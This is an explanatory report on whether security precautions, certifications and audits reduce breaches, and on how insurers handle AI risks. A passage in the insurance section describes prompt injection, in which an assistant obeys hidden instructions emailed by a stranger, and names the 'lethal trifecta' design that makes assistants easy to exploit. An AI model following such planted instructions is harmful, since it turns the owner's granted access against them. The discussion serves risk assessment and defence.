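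In the raw survey answers, as in the hospital data, companies with more precautions had more incidents. Many had probably added precautions after an attack. Gandal and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects how many precautions a company takes but affects incidents only through those precautions. Their instrument was whether a company had fully followed a set of government security guidelines from June 2017, well before the 12 months the survey covered. They limited the analysis to the 993 companies that knew of the guidelines.

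| | Followed the guidelines fully | Followed them partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of precautions | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Had to handle an attack | 42% | 49% |

These averages are enough for a rough version of the calculation:

(42 − 49) ÷ (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −6

Each additional precaution lowers the chance of having to handle an attack by about 6 percentage points. The full analysis also accounts for company size, industry and internet use. For large, high-revenue companies that use cloud services, going from 13 to 18 precautions lowers the estimated chance from 81 to 58 per cent, or a little under 5 points per precaution.

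Gandal and colleagues also identified six basic precautions that are fairly easy to adopt: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software its maker still supports, and encryption. Among the riskiest companies, which were large and used both online sales and cloud services, having all six lowered the chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent. Only 37 per cent of the companies had all six. Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the British government, is based on a similarly short set of technical controls, so the result supports the scheme's approach but doesn't show that certification itself helps.

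The main doubt concerns the instrument, following the guidelines, which Gandal and colleagues interpret as a sign that a company is vigilant. A vigilant company probably does other useful things that the survey did not list, such as configuring its software carefully, and the estimated effect of the 20 precautions would include their benefits. Adopting the six basics without the vigilance may therefore have a much smaller effect than estimated.

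The survey also defines an incident broadly, including attempts that a security team had to deal with. Only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported harm. A precaution that blocks attacks before the team has to deal with them would lower the count even if none of those attacks would have done damage. The study doesn't estimate the effect of individual precautions either, so it cannot show which items belong on a short list.

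### ISO 27001 and SOC 2

Companies that sell software to other companies often have to show a certificate or an audit report, and ISO 27001 and SOC 2 are two of the most common. ISO 27001 is an international standard that sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an information security management system, which identifies risks and applies controls (Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind, 2026, *Certification as a compensation mechanism for weak regulation*). An ISO 27001 certificate therefore concerns the management system more than the strength of any one defence.

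*Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* (Schoenfeld, 2024) describes a voluntary audit that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed because companies keep financial systems on outside cloud platforms, which attackers may reach. SOC 2 is the version that covers security. A Type 1 report assesses the design of a company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. According to Schoenfeld, the readers are mainly the audited company's business customers.

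Evidence on whether either one reduces breaches is scarce. The closest is a 2023 analysis of ISO 27001 at Norwegian electricity-grid operators, which looked at technical security instead of breaches. Certification had a significant positive effect for small operators, an inconclusive one for medium-sized operators and an apparently negative one for large operators, according to the NTNU profile of Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard, who did the analysis.

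A small operator may have had no systematic approach to security before it sought the certificate, so even a basic one helps. A large operator probably has one already, and preparing documents for the auditor takes its engineers away from other work. This would also explain why compliance made no difference at hospitals with mature security operations. But Norway has few large grid operators, and one or two badly secured ones could have produced the negative result. Toftegaard's doctoral thesis recommends that regulators set both managerial and technical requirements and vary them with company size, which seems sensible even if the negative effect is due to chance.

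Other research summarised by Gandal and colleagues suggests that many companies choose controls without knowing whether they work. Executives in one set of interviews said compliance obligations often drove their spending, and they learned only ad hoc which investments had been effective. Finnish security managers tended to follow what other companies did. Another study found that share prices tended to do worse than expected when companies became compliant with ISO 27001. This is very indirect evidence about security, because investors may have been reacting to the cost.

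The scope of a report matters as much as its quality. HITRUST warns that even a professionally prepared report can be insufficient, because the assessment may not cover the service the customer is buying, may treat important controls as optional, and may exclude the company's own suppliers. HITRUST has a commercial interest in saying this, since its own security certification competes with both standards, but the warning is correct. A company that sells an AI assistant could have an excellent report on its billing system and offices while a separate supplier runs the language model and a third company stores the customer's documents. A customer should ask which of these the auditor examined before asking whether the result was good.

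### How careful companies can make a certificate look effective

A certification body can truthfully advertise that its customers suffer fewer breaches than other companies even if its certificate does nothing to prevent them. Suppose that, of 10,000 companies, 2,000 are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year, and 8,000 are careless and have a 5 per cent chance. The certificate does not change either figure. The table compares two invented markets that differ only in which companies apply for the certificate.

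| | Careful companies apply more | Careless companies apply more |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies certified | 1,200 of 2,000 | 200 of 2,000 |
| Careless companies certified | 400 of 8,000 | 1,600 of 8,000 |
| Expected breaches among certified companies | 32 of 1,600 (2.0%) | 82 of 1,800 (4.6%) |
| Expected breaches among uncertified companies | 388 of 8,400 (4.6%) | 338 of 8,200 (4.1%) |

In the first market, certified companies have 57 per cent fewer breaches than uncertified ones, but a careless company that bought the certificate would still have a 5 per cent chance of a breach.

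The second market is an example of adverse selection, in which the certificate attracts the companies that customers have most reason to avoid. This can happen when well-known companies see no need to pay for a seal because customers already trust them, while doubtful companies need one to reassure buyers. The test must also be easy to pass, since most careless applicants would fail a demanding one.

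Mirtsch and colleagues analysed 128 countries between 2006 and 2017 and found signs that organisations may use ISO 27001 certificates to reassure outsiders, especially where regulation is less strict. The number of certificates does not show whether a company in such a country is well run and wants to prove it, or has no better evidence to offer.

Comparing the same companies' breach rates before and after certification separates selection from a real effect. In the first market, the 1,600 certified companies would have had the same 2 per cent breach rate in the year before they applied. If their rate had instead fallen from 4 per cent to 2 per cent after certification, while similar uncertified companies saw no change, certification would probably explain some of the drop. A certification body that publishes only its customers' current breach rate omits their rate before certification, which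 is the figure a prospective customer needs most.

### Which measurements predicted breaches

Direct technical measurements have predicted breaches better than managers' opinions have. Gandal and colleagues describe a 2015 study that collected data from the internet on errors in how organisations had set up their networks and on malicious traffic, such as spam, coming from those networks. These crude measurements helped predict which organisations would later report a breach. The researchers did not need anyone's cooperation, so the organisations had no opportunity to prepare.

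Such measurements may work as signs of general carelessness, since intruders seldom get in through a misconfigured mail server. By Goodhart's law, they would become worse predictors if companies learned of them and fixed only the visible errors. Red teams could reduce this problem by keeping some of their tests unannounced.

The timing of security spending seems to matter too. Gandal and colleagues report that a 2014 study by Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals that invested in security before any breach were less likely to suffer a later breach than those that invested after one. The later investors may have bought under pressure, or they may have been worse run to begin with.

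Nobody has published a study that compares later breaches in tested and untested AI products. Such a study would need the date and scope of each test, which findings the company fixed, and a breach count from a source other than the company, because a tested company may also have better logs and so record more breaches. It should use each product's earlier breach record as a baseline, so that a supplier does not get credit for having careful customers. A large cloud provider or insurer could probably collect this information more easily than a university.

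### Insurance for AI risks

Unlike most auditors, insurers lose money when they misjudge which precautions work. They ask companies about their security before selling a policy and see the claims afterwards, so for ordinary software they can compare precautions with losses, at least those the policy covers. They are still deciding which AI losses to cover.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats, drawn largely from the OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS, with 26 insurance items. Fourteen of the items were policies or additions to policies that offer AI cover, six were ordinary policies, such as cyber and crime insurance, and six were exclusions. Three people independently judged whether each item covered each threat, excluded it, was unclear about it or did not address it.

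The researchers relied mostly on insurers' public statements. They usually counted a threat, such as hallucination, as covered if a product page named it, although the contract might contain conditions that the page omits. They treat the result as an upper limit on visibly available cover. The data include no record of claims paid, so they cannot show whether companies that pass a test based on an OWASP list make fewer claims.

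Some insurers are adding cover for AI risks while others are moving to exclude them. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy when real data stop resembling the training data. Armilla advertises cover for hallucination, and Coalition advertises cover for deepfakes. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use, has produced clauses that exclude losses from generative AI.

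Other losses fall between these, under older policies that neither explicitly cover nor explicitly exclude AI. Leung and colleagues call this silent exposure. For example, a cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system. If a stranger emails hidden instructions to a company and its own assistant follows them, a lawyer could argue either that the stranger gained access or that the assistant used the access its owner had given it. OWASP would classify the event as prompt injection either way, but the company's insurance payout depends on which argument prevails.

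Insurers can therefore use the security lists as a vocabulary, but the lists do not settle what a policy covers. An invented legal citation may lead to a claim for professional negligence, while a fake video of an executive may count as crime. Leung and colleagues kept some threats separate, even though they are nearly the same in security terms, because different policies might cover them.

They single out one design as needing controls before an insurer covers it. An assistant is especially easy to exploit when it can read private data, receives content from untrusted sources and can send information out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". An insurer could check for all three conditions by examining the assistant's permissions, without sending it any malicious prompts.

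The hardest risk to insure is a failure in a model that many companies use. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year, and its yearly payout will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 customers depend on the same model and suffer losses only when it fails, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion about once a century.

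Leung and colleagues consider this the clearest new problem that AI creates for insurance. Testing each customer's application separately would do little to solve it, because all 1,000 could pass and still fail together when the supplier changes the model. An insurer would also need to know which model each customer uses and whether the customer could keep working without it.
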